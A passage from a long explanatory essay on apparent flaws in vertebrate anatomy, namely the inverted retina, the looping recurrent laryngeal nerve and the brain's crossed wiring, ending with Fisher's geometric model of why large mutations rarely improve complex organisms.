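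A clear light path hasn't given octopuses especially sharp sight. Biologists measure sharpness by how many pairs of dark and light stripes an animal can tell apart within one degree of its view. Hanke and Kelber report at least 1.7 pairs for the common octopus, though the experiments may have underestimated it. They report 3.1 to 6.8 for two related species, which is about as good as a cat. A person with normal sight can distinguish about 30. The octopus eye is about 20 millimetres across, nearly as large as the human eye at 24. But its retina has at most about 55,000 photoreceptors per square millimetre, compared with up to about 200,000 cones in the centre of a human retina.

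This doesn't show that the octopus arrangement is worse, since octopus and vertebrate eyes differ in many other ways. Octopuses have a different kind of photoreceptor with only one pigment, are probably colour-blind, and often search for food by touch. But their eyes prove that a camera-like eye with photoreceptors facing the light is physically possible.

### Why the photoreceptors face backwards

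Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, trace the vertebrate arrangement to the folding of the embryo. A vertebrate's nervous system begins as the neural plate, a flat sheet of cells on the embryo's back. The sheet's edges rise and join to form the neural tube, so its outer surface becomes the tube's lining. In the distant ancestors of vertebrates, photoreceptors on the sheet pointed outwards, but once the sheet folded, they pointed into the tube's hollow centre.

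Later, the side walls at the front of the tube bulged out towards the skin to form a pair of eyes. Light from outside now reached the photoreceptors from behind. Each bulge then caved in to form a cup with two layers. The inner layer is the retina and the outer layer is the pigment epithelium. The photoreceptors still point into what remains of the hollow between these layers, and therefore away from the lens.

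This was harmless at first because, as Cisek and Hayden explain, the early chordates from which vertebrates arose were almost transparent and used light only to set their daily rhythms and occasionally to escape a passing shadow. By the time eyes formed detailed images, the embryo built the rest of the visual system around photoreceptors that faced inwards. A mutation that turned them round would move their output ends away from the bipolar cells and their light-catching ends away from the pigment epithelium. The animal would probably be blind, even if a completely redesigned eye would work very well. Making the layers in front more transparent was a much smaller change, and every improvement helped. Cephalopods don't form a neural tube in this way, so their photoreceptors never folded inwards.

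Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994 that small evolutionary steps could turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into an image-forming eye in a few hundred thousand years. Yet in the roughly 500 million years since vertebrates appeared, none is known to have reversed the inverted retina of its paired eyes. Yoshimatsu and Baden (2024) note in *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* that all living sighted vertebrates share the same basic retinal circuit.

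This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. The inverted retina may also have been avoidable. Many lizards have a small third eye on top of the head, the parietal eye, which grows as a bulge from the same region of the embryonic brain as the paired eyes. Its photoreceptors face the light because its retina forms from the wall of the bulge furthest from the skin, whereas the retina of the paired eyes forms from the nearest wall. The folding of the neural tube therefore makes an inverted retina inevitable only if the retina forms from the wall nearest the skin, and the development of the paired eyes now depends on both the folding and the use of that wall.

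Accounts differ about when the inversion arose. Carreras (2018), in *The inverted retina and the evolution of vertebrates*, points out that amphioxus, a small fish-like chordate without a backbone, also has an inverted retina in its single eye, whereas sea squirt larvae have photoreceptors that face the light. He concludes that the inversion is older than the vertebrates and that amphioxus is their closest relative. Genetic evidence increasingly favours sea squirts instead. If sea squirts are the closest relative, either they lost the inverted arrangement or vertebrates and amphioxus acquired it separately.

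In *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, Oomens (2024) argues that earlier embryological accounts, including Carreras's, leave the inversion itself unexplained. He proposes that a light-sensitive patch bulged outwards until it became a transparent ball on a stalk. Light entering the front of the ball would cross it and strike the photoreceptors on the far side from behind. In his model, about 73 per cent of the photoreceptors end up in the rear half, where they could form a crude image once a dark outer layer had blocked light from other directions. The model shows that such an organ could have worked, but it can't show that any animal had one.

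These accounts differ on the route, but in each the inward-facing photoreceptors are a by-product of something else, and none explains the orientation by selection for a better image. The claim that it originated as a historical accident is therefore fairly secure, although the details remain uncertain.

### Did two eyes come from one?

Another puzzle is why the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain. The eyes of squid and insects form from the skin on the sides of the head. In the preprint *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*, Kafetzis, Bok, Nilsson and Tom Baden, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, propose that our ancestors lost eyes like these and later evolved new ones from a single eye in the middle of the head. The paper appeared in *Current Biology* in February 2026.

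Their best evidence comes from the types of cell in the retina. Nilsson, in *Evolution of Eyes*, explains that nearly all animal photoreceptors are one of two kinds. Ciliary photoreceptors catch light with a modified cilium, a hair-like extension of the cell, and rhabdomeric ones with densely packed tubes of membrane. In most animals, rhabdomeric photoreceptors dominate the eyes at the sides of the head, while ciliary ones sit in the middle and play no part in vision. The vertebrate retina combines the two. Its rods and cones are ciliary, but its ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells seem to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors. *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception* describes striking similarities between ganglion cells and rhabdomeric photoreceptors, including the light-sensitive protein melanopsin. It would explain the mixture if the vertebrate eye evolved from an eye in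 the middle of the head that already contained both kinds.

Evidence from embryos and living animals also supports this idea. The pineal complex, a group of light-sensitive or hormone-producing organs on top of the brain, grows from the same part of the embryonic brain as the paired eyes. In the parietal eye, which is part of this complex in some species, photoreceptors connect directly to ganglion cells. The retina could have evolved from this simpler circuit. *Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* had suggested in 2019 that the paired eyes arose by reusing the genes of a median eye.

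This sequence of events is a scenario built to fit the evidence. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes ancestors that lived mostly buried in the sea floor about 560 million years ago and filtered food from the water. They hardly moved, so they needed only a patch of light-sensitive cells on top of the head to track day and night and their own position. When some of their descendants began to swim, a cup that sensed the direction of light formed on each side of this patch. The cups later moved to the sides of the head and became the retinas.

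No known fossil shows any of these stages. Nilsson says he doesn't know whether the lost paired eyes formed images or were only light-sensitive cells. The scenario is a theoretical synthesis, as Ars Technica's *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (2026) calls it, so Lund University's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* goes too far in saying that researchers "have found" this ancestry. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who did not take part, told Zimmer that "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing pineal and retinal cells across many species, since the scenario implies deep molecular similarities between them. Baden's group has begun to do this in zebrafish.

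*Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period*, by Lei, Zhang and colleagues, describes 518-million-year-old fossils of early vertebrates with a second pair of eyes on top of the head. This fits a common origin for the paired eyes and the pineal complex, but the median-eye scenario did not include a second pair with lenses and retinas. Nilsson suggests that a duplication of the whole genome may have produced the extra pair.

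If the proposal is right, the accident that led to the inverted retina began even earlier, when a burrowing animal lost the eyes on the sides of its head. The photoreceptors would still face inwards for the same reason, since both explanations start with light-sensitive tissue in the wall of the neural tube.

### What the arrangement costs

Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009), in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, defend the arrangement but concede that the tissue in front of the photoreceptors scatters some light, which dims and blurs the image. In humans, blood vessels also run through this tissue and cast shadows on the photoreceptors. The shadows stay in the same place on the retina, so the visual system adapts to them and people normally don't see them.

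The axons run in front of the photoreceptors, so they also have to let light through. Most long axons in vertebrates have a fatty coating, myelin, which speeds up signals but scatters light. *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina* describes the axons in a bird's retina as a balance between speed, timing, energy use and transparency.

The most serious drawback is that the retina can detach. The hollow between the two layers of the embryonic cup closes, but the layers never fuse. If fluid gets between them, the photoreceptors lose contact with the pigment epithelium and the choroid, and they die unless a surgeon reattaches the retina in time. Retinal detachment affects roughly one person in 10,000 each year. The weakness results directly from the way the eye folds as it forms, and the octopus retina has no equivalent gap. Detachment has probably had little effect on human evolution,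 because most cases occur after people have had their children.

The inverted retina impairs everyday vision only slightly. Human vision is sharpest at the fovea, a small pit in the retina at the centre of gaze. The inner neurons lie to the side of this pit and no vessels cross its centre, so light passes through very little tissue before it reaches the cones. Acuity there comes close to the limits set by diffraction at the pupil and the spacing of the cones. The blind spot and the risk of detachment are defects, but it is hard to argue that the eye as a whole performs badly.

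### What the arrangement gains

The inverted retina saves space. An eye needs space between its lens and its photoreceptors to focus an image, and an inverted retina can fit its neurons there. If the neurons lay behind the photoreceptors, they would make the eye larger. Kröger and Biehlmaier argue that this matters most in small eyes. Suppose, for illustration, that the neurons form a layer 0.15 millimetres thick around the whole eye. Moving this layer behind the photoreceptors would increase the diameter of a human eye from 24 to 24.3 millimetres and its volume by about 4 per cent. An eye 1 millimetre across would grow to 1.3 millimetres, and its volume would more than double.

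The first vertebrates were small, and so are most newly hatched fish today. Kröger and Biehlmaier conclude that the inverted retina probably made it easier for image-forming eyes to evolve in vertebrates. If so, a population at that stage would have had little to gain from the opposite arrangement. In a human eye, however, the inverted retina saves little space, while the vessels and the risk of detachment remain.

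Another advantage is that the extra neurons inside the eye can compress the image before it travels to the brain. Baden and Nilsson argue in *Is our retina really upside down?* (2022) that this is one of many benefits of an inverted design that vertebrates might never have exploited if they had started the other way round. A human eye has roughly 100 million photoreceptors and about a million axons in its optic nerve. If every photoreceptor had its own axon, as in an octopus, and the axons stayed the same size, the nerve would have a hundred times the cross-section and be ten times as thick. An eye attached to such a nerve would be much harder to turn. An octopus can manage with 20 to 30 million axons partly because its optic lobes are close behind its eyes.

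But this is an argument for having neurons in the eye, and they could do the same work behind the photoreceptors. Baden and Nilsson may be right that the space in front of the photoreceptors gave vertebrates the opportunity to evolve these neurons. In that case the inversion had a useful consequence, but an engineer who already knew about retinal processing could include it without inverting the retina.

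A better argument for the present orientation is that it keeps the photoreceptors in contact with the tissue that supplies them. Photoreceptors use a lot of energy and constantly rebuild their light-catching ends. *Rod photoreceptors have a dual dependency on both aerobic glycolysis and OXPHOS* describes how glucose passes from the blood in the choroid through the pigment epithelium to the photoreceptors. The photoreceptors turn much of this glucose into lactate, which the pigment epithelium takes up and uses as fuel. The pigment epithelium also digests worn-out membrane and helps to restore the pigments that light has bleached. If the photoreceptors faced the light but still needed this contact, the dark pigment epithelium and the dense blood vessels of the choroid would have to lie in front of them.

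This shows that turning the photoreceptors alone would be disastrous, but not that every eye needs the vertebrate arrangement. Cephalopods recycle their visual pigment within a retina that faces the light, and Gavriouchkina and colleagues found that some of the genes for this recycling are active there. *The Origin of the Vertebrate Eye* proposes a scenario in which the need for contact with the pigment epithelium appears partway through the evolution of the vertebrate eye, so this need may be partly a result of the inversion. That would be a case of lock-in, in which an early arrangement persists because other parts have come to depend on it.

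### Light guides and a retina without oxygen

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of the inverted retina concerns Müller cells. These long support cells run from the front of the retina to the photoreceptors, the same direction the light travels. In 2007, Kristian Franze and colleagues examined intact retinas under the microscope and found that Müller cells let light through with little scattering. They also used laser light to hold single cells between two optical fibres, and showed that each cell could carry light from one fibre to the other. The cells can do this because they bend light more strongly than the tissue around them, so light that enters at one end tends to stay inside, as it does in an optical fibre.

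*Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, an article by Amichai Labin and Erez Ribak published by the optics society SPIE, describes a computer model of the human retina as an array of funnel-shaped Müller cells in a slightly scattering background. In the model, light that came through the centre of the pupil travelled down the cells to the cones, while stray light mostly missed the cells and reached the rods. The colour of the light made little difference. But in 2014, Labin, Ribak and colleagues combined modelling with measurements on isolated guinea pig retinas and found that the Müller cells concentrated green to red light on the cones and let more of the blue and violet light leak to the rods. This would help colour vision in daylight with little loss at night. The measurements make it likely that Müller cells guide light in a living eye, but it is less certain how much they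 improve an animal's vision.

A bird's retina, by contrast, has almost no blood vessels. According to Quanta Magazine's *How the Bird Eye Was Pushed to an Evolutionary Extreme* (2026), biologists wondered for centuries how it obtains oxygen. In January 2026, Christian Damsgaard of Aarhus University and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the inner retina works without oxygen. The University of Oldenburg's *Birds retinas function without oxygen* reports that the genes for breaking down sugar without oxygen were highly active in the inner layers, and that the retina took up labelled glucose much faster than the rest of the brain. The glucose comes from the pecten, a comb of blood vessels that juts into the eye. According to American Scientist, the pecten releases the glucose into the gel that fills the eye and helps to remove waste.

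This keeps the light path clear, which the University of Southern Denmark says makes birds' vision sharper. But it is inefficient, because sugar yields about fifteen times less energy without oxygen. Birds still rely on this inefficient supply, which suggests that a clear light path benefits them greatly. The evidence is only indirect, since their ancestors may never have had retinal vessels to lose. If the neurons lay behind the photoreceptors, vessels could supply them with oxygen without casting a shadow.

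### Why a remedy doesn't prove the design was best

Labin and Ribak conclude that the retina developed its inverted shape to improve vision in the ways their model describes. This conclusion gets the order of events wrong if the photoreceptors turned inwards in animals that formed no images. Their model explains how light gets through an inverted retina, but an eye with its neurons behind the photoreceptors wouldn't need to guide light past them. Similarly, the mutation M182T helps beta-lactamase only after G238S has made the enzyme less stable.

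The SPIE article also treats the presence of the inverted retina in all vertebrates as a sign that it is efficient. But all vertebrates inherited it from a common ancestor, so the many thousands of species that share it count as only one case.

Adaptations that compensate for the inverted retina's flaws can even make a better design harder to reach. Müller cells and the fovea raise the fitness of an animal with an inverted retina, but they would be of little use to one whose photoreceptors had turned halfway. As the inverted eye improves, a lineage would lose more fitness in evolving toward the alternative, so a very good inverted eye may be less likely than a poor one to make that change.

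A remedy could also do more than repair the damage. A funnel-shaped cell that collects light over a wide area and concentrates it on a cone might deliver more light than the cone would catch on its own. A fair comparison would be with a vertebrate eye whose retina wasn't inverted and which had also had hundreds of millions of years of improvement. No such eye exists, and nobody has specified one in full, with several kinds of cone, layers of neurons behind them and a way to renew the photoreceptors, so any comparison is tentative. For a very small animal, the extra space this eye needed might outweigh any gain, but for a large one it looks better than the present eye, because it could avoid the blind spot and the vessels in the light path with little increase in size.

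Camera engineers have faced a simpler version of the problem. In most early digital cameras, the metal wiring of the image sensor lay in front of the parts that detect light, and manufacturers added tiny lenses to direct light past it. In about 2009, they began selling consumer cameras with the sensor turned around so that light reached the detectors first. This required new manufacturing methods but let small sensors catch more light. Engineers could make the change because a sensor doesn't have to work while it is being redesigned.

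## The recurrent laryngeal nerve and crossed brain wiring

A better recurrent laryngeal nerve is easy to describe, whereas nobody has fully specified an eye that would replace the inverted retina. The nerve connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box, at the top of the neck. It runs down past the larynx, loops under a large artery and runs back up. A direct nerve would be much shorter, and a few people have one on one side of the body. Their anatomy helps explain why evolution has kept the detour.

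### From the brainstem to the chest and back

The nerve's fibres leave the brainstem as part of the vagus nerve, which runs down the neck beside the carotid artery. On the right, the recurrent nerve branches off at the base of the neck and loops under the subclavian artery, which supplies the right arm. On the left, it branches off in the chest and loops under the arch of the aorta, the main artery from the heart. Both nerves then run up between the windpipe and the oesophagus to the larynx.

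*A Variant Nerve That Mimics the Left Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve* (Altounian, Tran and colleagues, 2015) explains that the two recurrent laryngeal nerves control nearly all the muscles inside the larynx, including the only pair that opens the vocal folds. Damage to one nerve makes the voice hoarse, while damage to both leaves a person mute and can make breathing difficult. The Roman physician Galen demonstrated the loss of voice in the second century by cutting both nerves in a squealing pig.

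The route makes sense in an early embryo, which has no neck. Its heart lies close to its head, and a row of swellings, the pharyngeal arches, forms on each side of its throat. In fish, these arches become the gill supports. Each arch has a nerve, and most also have an artery, called an aortic arch, that carries blood from the heart towards the back. Most muscles of the larynx develop from the sixth pharyngeal arch. The nerve to this arch takes a short, straight path on the tail side of the sixth aortic arch.

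Then the neck grows between the head and the heart. The nerve passes beneath the arteries, so they pull it down with them as they move into the chest with the heart. Since the nerve is already attached to both the brainstem and the developing larynx, it has to lengthen into a loop.

The left and right nerves take different paths because the arteries develop differently on each side, as Washington State University's *Fate of the aortic arches and asymmetry of the recurrent laryngeal nerves* describes. On the left, part of the sixth aortic arch becomes the ductus arteriosus, a vessel that lets blood bypass the lungs before birth and later shrinks to a ligament. The left nerve stays hooked under it, beside the aorta. On the right, most of the sixth arch disappears and there is no fifth, so the nerve slips upwards until it catches on the fourth, which becomes the first part of the right subclavian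 artery.

McGill Office for Science and Society's *The “Unintelligent Design” of the Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve* puts the nerve's detour in humans at about 10 centimetres. *A Monument of Inefficiency* (Wedel, 2011) reports that the largest giraffes have necks of 2.4 metres, so the nerve's path down and back approaches 5 metres.

Wedel argues that the longest-necked dinosaurs had an even longer nerve. Living amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals all have the loop, so their common ancestor almost certainly had it, and the sauropod dinosaurs would have inherited it. A *Supersaurus* vertebra 1.38 metres long suggests a neck of at least 14 metres, which implies nerve cells at least 28 metres long between the brainstem and the larynx. No fossil preserves such a nerve, but *Supersaurus* could have lacked it only if it developed differently from every living four-limbed vertebrate.

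Other nerve cells in the same dinosaur were probably even longer, because some touch-sensitive cells in living vertebrates run from the skin to the brainstem. The path from the tip of the tail would have been about 35 metres long. Wedel doesn't count this as poor design, because a signal from the tail has to cover that distance anyway.

### What the detour costs

A longer nerve delays signals. If a direct nerve in a large giraffe would be about 20 centimetres long, the detour adds about 4.6 metres. Wedel uses a speed of about 100 metres per second for fast nerve fibres. Signals would take 46 milliseconds to cover the extra distance at that speed, and 92 milliseconds at half that speed. In a human, an extra 10 centimetres adds only 1 or 2 milliseconds.

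Even the giraffe's delay may do little harm. When an animal swallows, the muscles of its throat and larynx must contract in order, but the brain can allow for a constant delay by sending the command to the larynx earlier. It can't do this for an unexpected event, such as food entering the windpipe. The nerve also carries sensation from below the vocal folds, so a protective reflex that used it in both directions would be delayed twice as long. Giraffes partly compensate with thicker fibres that have more myelin. But the slowest pain fibres conduct at about 0.5 metres per second, and would need about ten seconds to carry a signal 5 metres.

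The best evidence of harm comes from horses. In recurrent laryngeal neuropathy, the muscle that opens the left side of the larynx wastes away. This narrows the airway, so the horse works harder to breathe and often makes a roaring noise when it runs. According to *A genome‐wide association study for recurrent laryngeal neuropathy in the Thoroughbred horse*, the disease affects 15 to 19 per cent of Thoroughbreds, and several studies link it to height.

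In horses, damage to the recurrent laryngeal nerve seems to depend on the nerve's length. *Recognising the potential of large animals for modelling neuromuscular junction physiology* reports that the recurrent laryngeal nerves contain the horse's longest motor axons, at up to 2.5 metres, and that the left nerve is longer than the right. *Genomic analysis establishes correlation between growth and laryngeal neuropathy in Thoroughbreds* notes that the axons degenerate at their far end, that only the left side of the larynx shows clinical signs, and that the horse's other peripheral nerves remain healthy. *Asymmetric recurrent laryngeal nerve conduction velocities and dorsal cricoarytenoid muscle electromyographic characteristics* found that even in horses with a normal larynx, the far part of the left nerve conducted more slowly than the same part of the right.

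Another possible cause is that the aorta squeezes or stretches the nerve. However, *Investigation of the Pathogenesis of Roaring (Hemiplegia Laryngis)* describes an old dissection of a roaring horse that showed no sign of either. The left nerve was mostly normal in the chest but had lost all its fibres near the larynx. One horse can't establish the cause, but this pattern of damage is what one would expect if the ends of very long axons are hard to maintain. An axon depends on proteins made in the cell body, and in humans and small laboratory animals the slowest of these move no more than about a millimetre a day. At that rate they would take nearly seven years to travel 2.5 metres. Large animals probably transport them faster, though Wedel notes that nobody has shown this.

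The exact cause of the disease is still unclear, and genes other than those that affect height may contribute. Breeders also selected Thoroughbreds for racing, so the figures don't show how much the detour harmed wild horses. Still, a direct nerve would probably have spared many of these animals the disease.

In humans, the detour mainly causes trouble during surgery. *Exercise Induced Laryngeal Obstruction in Humans and Equines* identifies operations on the chest, head and neck as the leading cause of paralysis on the left side of the larynx. Heart and chest operations put the left nerve at risk only because the detour takes it into the chest. But surgery is too recent to have influenced the nerve's evolution.

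### People with a direct nerve

Henry, Sanna and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, combined 53 studies of 33,571 right-sided nerves. About 0.7 per cent ran directly from the vagus to the larynx without descending into the chest. The figure was 1.4 per cent in dissected bodies, perhaps because surgeons have a more limited view and miss some cases. *Surgical anatomy of the recurrent laryngeal nerve*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found almost the same overall frequency, with 39 direct nerves among 4,974 right sides.

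People with a direct nerve usually also have an unusual right subclavian artery. In these people the right fourth aortic arch disappears in the embryo, so nothing pulls the nerve down. The artery forms from other vessels instead, branches from the far end of the aortic arch and usually passes behind the oesophagus. Henry and colleagues give the share of direct nerves that occur with this artery as 86.7 per cent in one place and 89.3 per cent in another. In some of the remaining cases, surgeons may have mistaken a connection between two other nerves for a direct laryngeal nerve.

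The direct nerve causes no symptoms, according to *A Computed Tomography Study on the Prevalence of Lusorian Artery*, so a direct route works. The rerouted artery that comes with it is usually harmless too, but *A non-recurrent inferior laryngeal nerve in a man undergoing thyroidectomy* reports that nearly 5 per cent of people who have the artery experience difficulty swallowing or other symptoms. This is a kind of pleiotropy, since one change in development shortens the nerve and reroutes the artery.

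On the left, the same change would remove part of the aorta. Henry and colleagues found only two direct nerves among 20,006 left sides, both in people with situs inversus, a condition in which the internal organs are mirrored. In these people, the right nerve loops under the aorta instead. Altounian and colleagues know of nobody with a direct nerve on both sides.

This helps explain why long-necked animals haven't lost the detour. A giraffe with the available change, a direct nerve on the right, would still have the full loop on the left, and signals might reach its two vocal folds at different times unless its nervous system compensated. A horse with the same change would still be at risk of paralysis on the left.

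The superior laryngeal nerve may offer a route that avoids the chest without any change to the arteries. It already runs directly from the vagus to the larynx, where it often has small connections with the recurrent nerve. The axons that control the laryngeal muscles would have to grow along it instead of the recurrent nerve, but no known four-limbed vertebrate has this arrangement. Wedel concludes that the recurrent route is too deeply embedded in development for an alternative to have evolved. That is likely, but in animals with short necks the gain may also have been too small for selection to favour.

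### Does the detour serve other organs?

The nerve also sends branches to the upper oesophagus and the windpipe, and Altounian and colleagues suggest that "recurrent pharyngeal nerve" would be a more accurate name. Supplying these organs doesn't require the nerve to take this route, although some defenders of its design argue that it does. The parts it supplies are in or near the neck, and the vagus passes them on its way down and could supply them from there.

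Another problem with the argument is that a nerve is a bundle of axons, and those that supply the oesophagus don't control the larynx. In dogs, the axons for the oesophagus usually form a separate nerve, the pararecurrent, while those for the larynx run to it without branching. The dog's laryngeal axons therefore make the whole detour without serving anything else. Altounian and colleagues found a similar arrangement on the left side of an 82-year-old man's body, where an additional nerve looped under the aorta and joined the network that supplies the oesophagus.

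Embryonic development explains the branches more simply. They supply tissue that develops from the same pharyngeal arch as the larynx, so the descending arteries pull their axons down too. The detour is therefore a good example of a historical limit. A direct nerve would work, but the position of an artery in the embryo, before the neck grows, prevents one from forming.

### The crossed pathways of the brain

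A more conspicuous oddity in the brain itself is that its left half controls the right side of the body and receives most of the sensation from it, and its right half does the same for the left. Anatomists call a pathway's crossing from one side to the other a decussation. Wessendorf and Wang (2026), in *Why is the right side of the brain responsible for the left*, report that 75 to 90 per cent of the axons in the human corticospinal tract, the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord, cross the midline.

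The two optic nerves meet beneath the brain at the optic chiasm, where axons from each eye can cross to the opposite side. The left half of the brain receives the right half of the scene, and vice versa. If an animal's eyes are on the sides of its head, nearly all the axons have to cross for this to happen. A primate's eyes face forwards and each sees both halves of the scene, so many axons stay on their own side. The share is about 45 per cent in primates and 2 per cent in mice, according to *Development of the Binocular Circuit*.

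Some pathways don't cross. Smell and taste signals go to the side of the brain they come from, and each half of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, serves its own side of the body. De Lussanet and Osse (2010) point out in *An Ancestral Axial Twist Explains the Contralateral Forebrain and the Optic Chiasm* that octopuses and insects have good eyes and skilled movements without systematically crossed pathways. The vertebrate arrangement is therefore not the only one that works, but it isn't an obvious flaw like the laryngeal detour, because crossing the midline adds very little to the length of a pathway.

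### Was the head once twisted?

De Lussanet and Osse propose that the crossing is a by-product of an ancestor of the vertebrates turning onto its left side more than 450 million years ago. In their account, its descendants regained their symmetry when the front of the head, with the eyes and forebrain, made another quarter turn in the same direction and the rest of the body made a quarter turn back. This left the forebrain upside down relative to the body, with left and right exchanged, so connections between matching sides had to cross.

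This would explain why smell doesn't cross, since the nose and forebrain would have turned together. It also fits sharks, in which visual signals cross twice and reach the forebrain on the same side as the eye. De Lussanet and Osse report tissue movements in zebrafish and chick embryos that resemble the proposed turns, but they concede that the fossil record is too poor to confirm any evolutionary scenario. *Opposite asymmetries of face and trunk and of kissing and hugging* cites slight asymmetries in the human body and behaviour as further evidence, though these could have other causes.

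Wessendorf and Wang object that most of the crossed pathways found in mammals didn't exist in early vertebrates. Later pathways might have had to cross because they connected parts that had already turned, but this doesn't explain two pathways that run from the midbrain to the spinal cord. Both cross in mammals, although neither end of either pathway lies in the part of the head that is supposed to have turned over. Taste signals are also a problem for the twist, because they pass from the hindbrain to the forebrain without changing sides. The twist might account for the optic chiasm, but it is a poor explanation of the whole pattern.

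Loosemore, Matthaei and Stanger (2020), in *An enigmatic translocation of the vertebrate primordial eye field*, start instead from an ancestor with a single eye in the middle of its head, as in the median-eye scenario for the retina. In a deep, cup-shaped eye, light from the left falls on the right wall, so each side of the brain would already have received the opposite side of the view. They propose that when this eye became two, cells from each half crossed the midline and preserved the arrangement. They reanalysed an older study of zebrafish embryos and calculated that about 70 per cent of 53 labelled eye cells had crossed. Later imaging found very little crossing. They reply that the newer methods may have missed it, but for now the evidence for their account is weak.

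### Vision first, then the rest

Wessendorf and Wang have a more convincing explanation of how the crossing spread. Every vertebrate group they examined has an optic chiasm, so it was probably present in the common ancestor. Visual signals go to the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains a map of the space around the animal. In many vertebrates, deeper layers of the tectum contain matching maps for touch and hearing, and neurons below them trigger movements towards or away from a target. If touch had stayed on its own side while vision crossed, the sight and the feel of an insect on the left flank would have reached opposite halves of the brain.

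Most of the other sensory and motor pathways later crossed as well. By the time mammals evolved, their ancestors' pathways for touch and movement had been crossed for almost 200 million years. The new cortex could connect to these pathways most simply if it was crossed too. An uncrossed cortex would have needed several additional crossings or a reorganisation of the older pathways. This lock-in requires only that the parts be wired compatibly, so the crossing itself need not have any advantage.

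The order of events is well supported, because it rests on which living animals have which pathways. The efficiency argument is less certain. Wessendorf and Wang predict that crossed wiring will prove more efficient than any plausible alternative, but nobody has compared them. Their account also does not explain the origin of the optic chiasm.

### Is crossing useful in itself?

Ramón y Cajal proposed in 1898 that the optic chiasm joins the views from the two eyes. The lens of each eye reverses its image, so in an animal with eyes on the sides of its head, uncrossed nerves would deliver the two halves of the panorama in the wrong order, and crossing them corrects this. He argued that the pathways for touch and movement then crossed to match. De Lussanet and Osse reply that the halves would rarely line up, because animals move their eyes, and that in most vertebrates few connections join the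 two sides of the forebrain. Cajal's idea that the other pathways followed vision has held up better, and Wessendorf and Wang build on it.

In *Why Decussate?*, Shinbrot and Young (2008) propose a geometric explanation for crossed wiring. They reason that it must bring a significant benefit, because crossing millions of axons requires tightly controlled development. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Brain's Connections to the Body Are Crisscrossed* illustrates their argument with a fingertip that feels letters on an upright pane of glass and then turns to feel letters on a horizontal one. With uncrossed connections, the brain's map would be flipped differently for each pane, and no rotation could turn one map into the other. The brain would have to keep reversing part of its map as the finger moved. Crossed connections are the simplest way to avoid such mapping errors.

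The geometry may be sound, but there is little biological evidence that it explains real brains. Wessendorf and Wang point out that the argument should apply to every pathway that preserves a map, yet the pathway from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex preserves a map without crossing. Inferring a benefit from complexity is also open to Gould and Lewontin's objection that a feature can persist without having been selected for its present form.

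The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that crossed wiring helps with steering. If a car has a sensor and a motor on each side, and a target on the right makes the left motor run faster, the car turns towards the target. However, uncrossed wiring would work equally well if the sensor slowed its motor instead. In a computer model that Wessendorf and Wang cite, animals were more likely to survive an injury to one side if the opposite half of the brain controlled that side, but nobody has tested this in living animals.

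Hedgehogs and moles have corticospinal tracts that run mainly on the same side, though they probably evolved from ancestors whose tracts crossed, so crossing may not be essential. This evidence is limited, because in most mammals the tract seems mainly to adjust incoming touch signals, and the rest of the wiring in hedgehogs and moles is still largely crossed. In humans, a mutation can change development more abruptly. People with a defect in one of the Robo receptors, which guide growing axons, have corticospinal tracts that fail to cross, but they also have a curved spine and can't move their eyes normally from side to side.

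The crossing is probably a legacy of early vertebrate vision, but it doesn't count as a historical limit, because nobody has shown that an uncrossed brain would be faster or more intelligent, or would use fewer resources.

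## Why large mutations rarely improve a complex brain

The developmental change that gives some people a direct laryngeal nerve also reroutes an artery. Such side effects are a general problem for natural selection, and they tend to get worse as organisms become more complex. In 1930 Ronald Fisher explained why with a geometric argument that took up no more than a page of his book (Tenaillon, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, 2014). The argument implies that a large mutation will almost never improve something as complex as a brain, even where there is no fitness valley to cross. Later biologists accepted the geometry but revised several of the conclusions.

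### Fisher's geometric model

In the model, an organism has n independent traits, whose values are its coordinates in an n-dimensional space. One point in this space, the optimum, is the best combination of values for the environment. Fitness depends only on the organism's distance from the optimum, z, and rises as z falls. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, changing all n traits at once, and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

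Fisher compared a mutation to a random adjustment of a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny adjustment has almost an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one will probably make it worse.

The chance of improvement can be worked out from geometry or, as in *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015), from probability. Let z be the organism's distance from the optimum, r the size of the mutation, and c the distance the mutation moves the organism directly towards the optimum. The rest of the movement is sideways, at right angles to that direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new squared distance from the optimum is z² − 2zc + r², which is less than z² only if c is greater than r²/(2z). A mutation therefore has to move the organism towards the optimum just to make up for its sideways movement.

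If the direction is random, c is zero on average. The squares of the movements along all n axes add up to r², so the average square of each is r²/n, and the standard deviation of c is r/√n. When n is large, c follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) quite closely. The threshold r²/2z lies r√n/2z standard deviations above the average, so the chance of improvement is about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. For an organism at a distance of 1 from the optimum, the formula gives these chances:

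| Size of mutation (r) | 10 traits | 100 traits | 1,000 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

The last figure is less than one in a hundred trillion. Because the formula contains the square root of n, multiplying the number of traits by a hundred reduces the chance as much as making the mutation ten times larger. The formula is slightly inaccurate when there are few traits (the exact figure for r = 0.5 and ten traits is 23 per cent), but the pattern is the same.

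This pattern occurs because a space with many dimensions has many directions that don't lead toward the optimum. In an organism with 1,000 traits, nearly all of the change caused by a random mutation is in those directions. The usual methods of training artificial neural networks avoid this problem by calculating a direction of improvement instead of choosing one at random.

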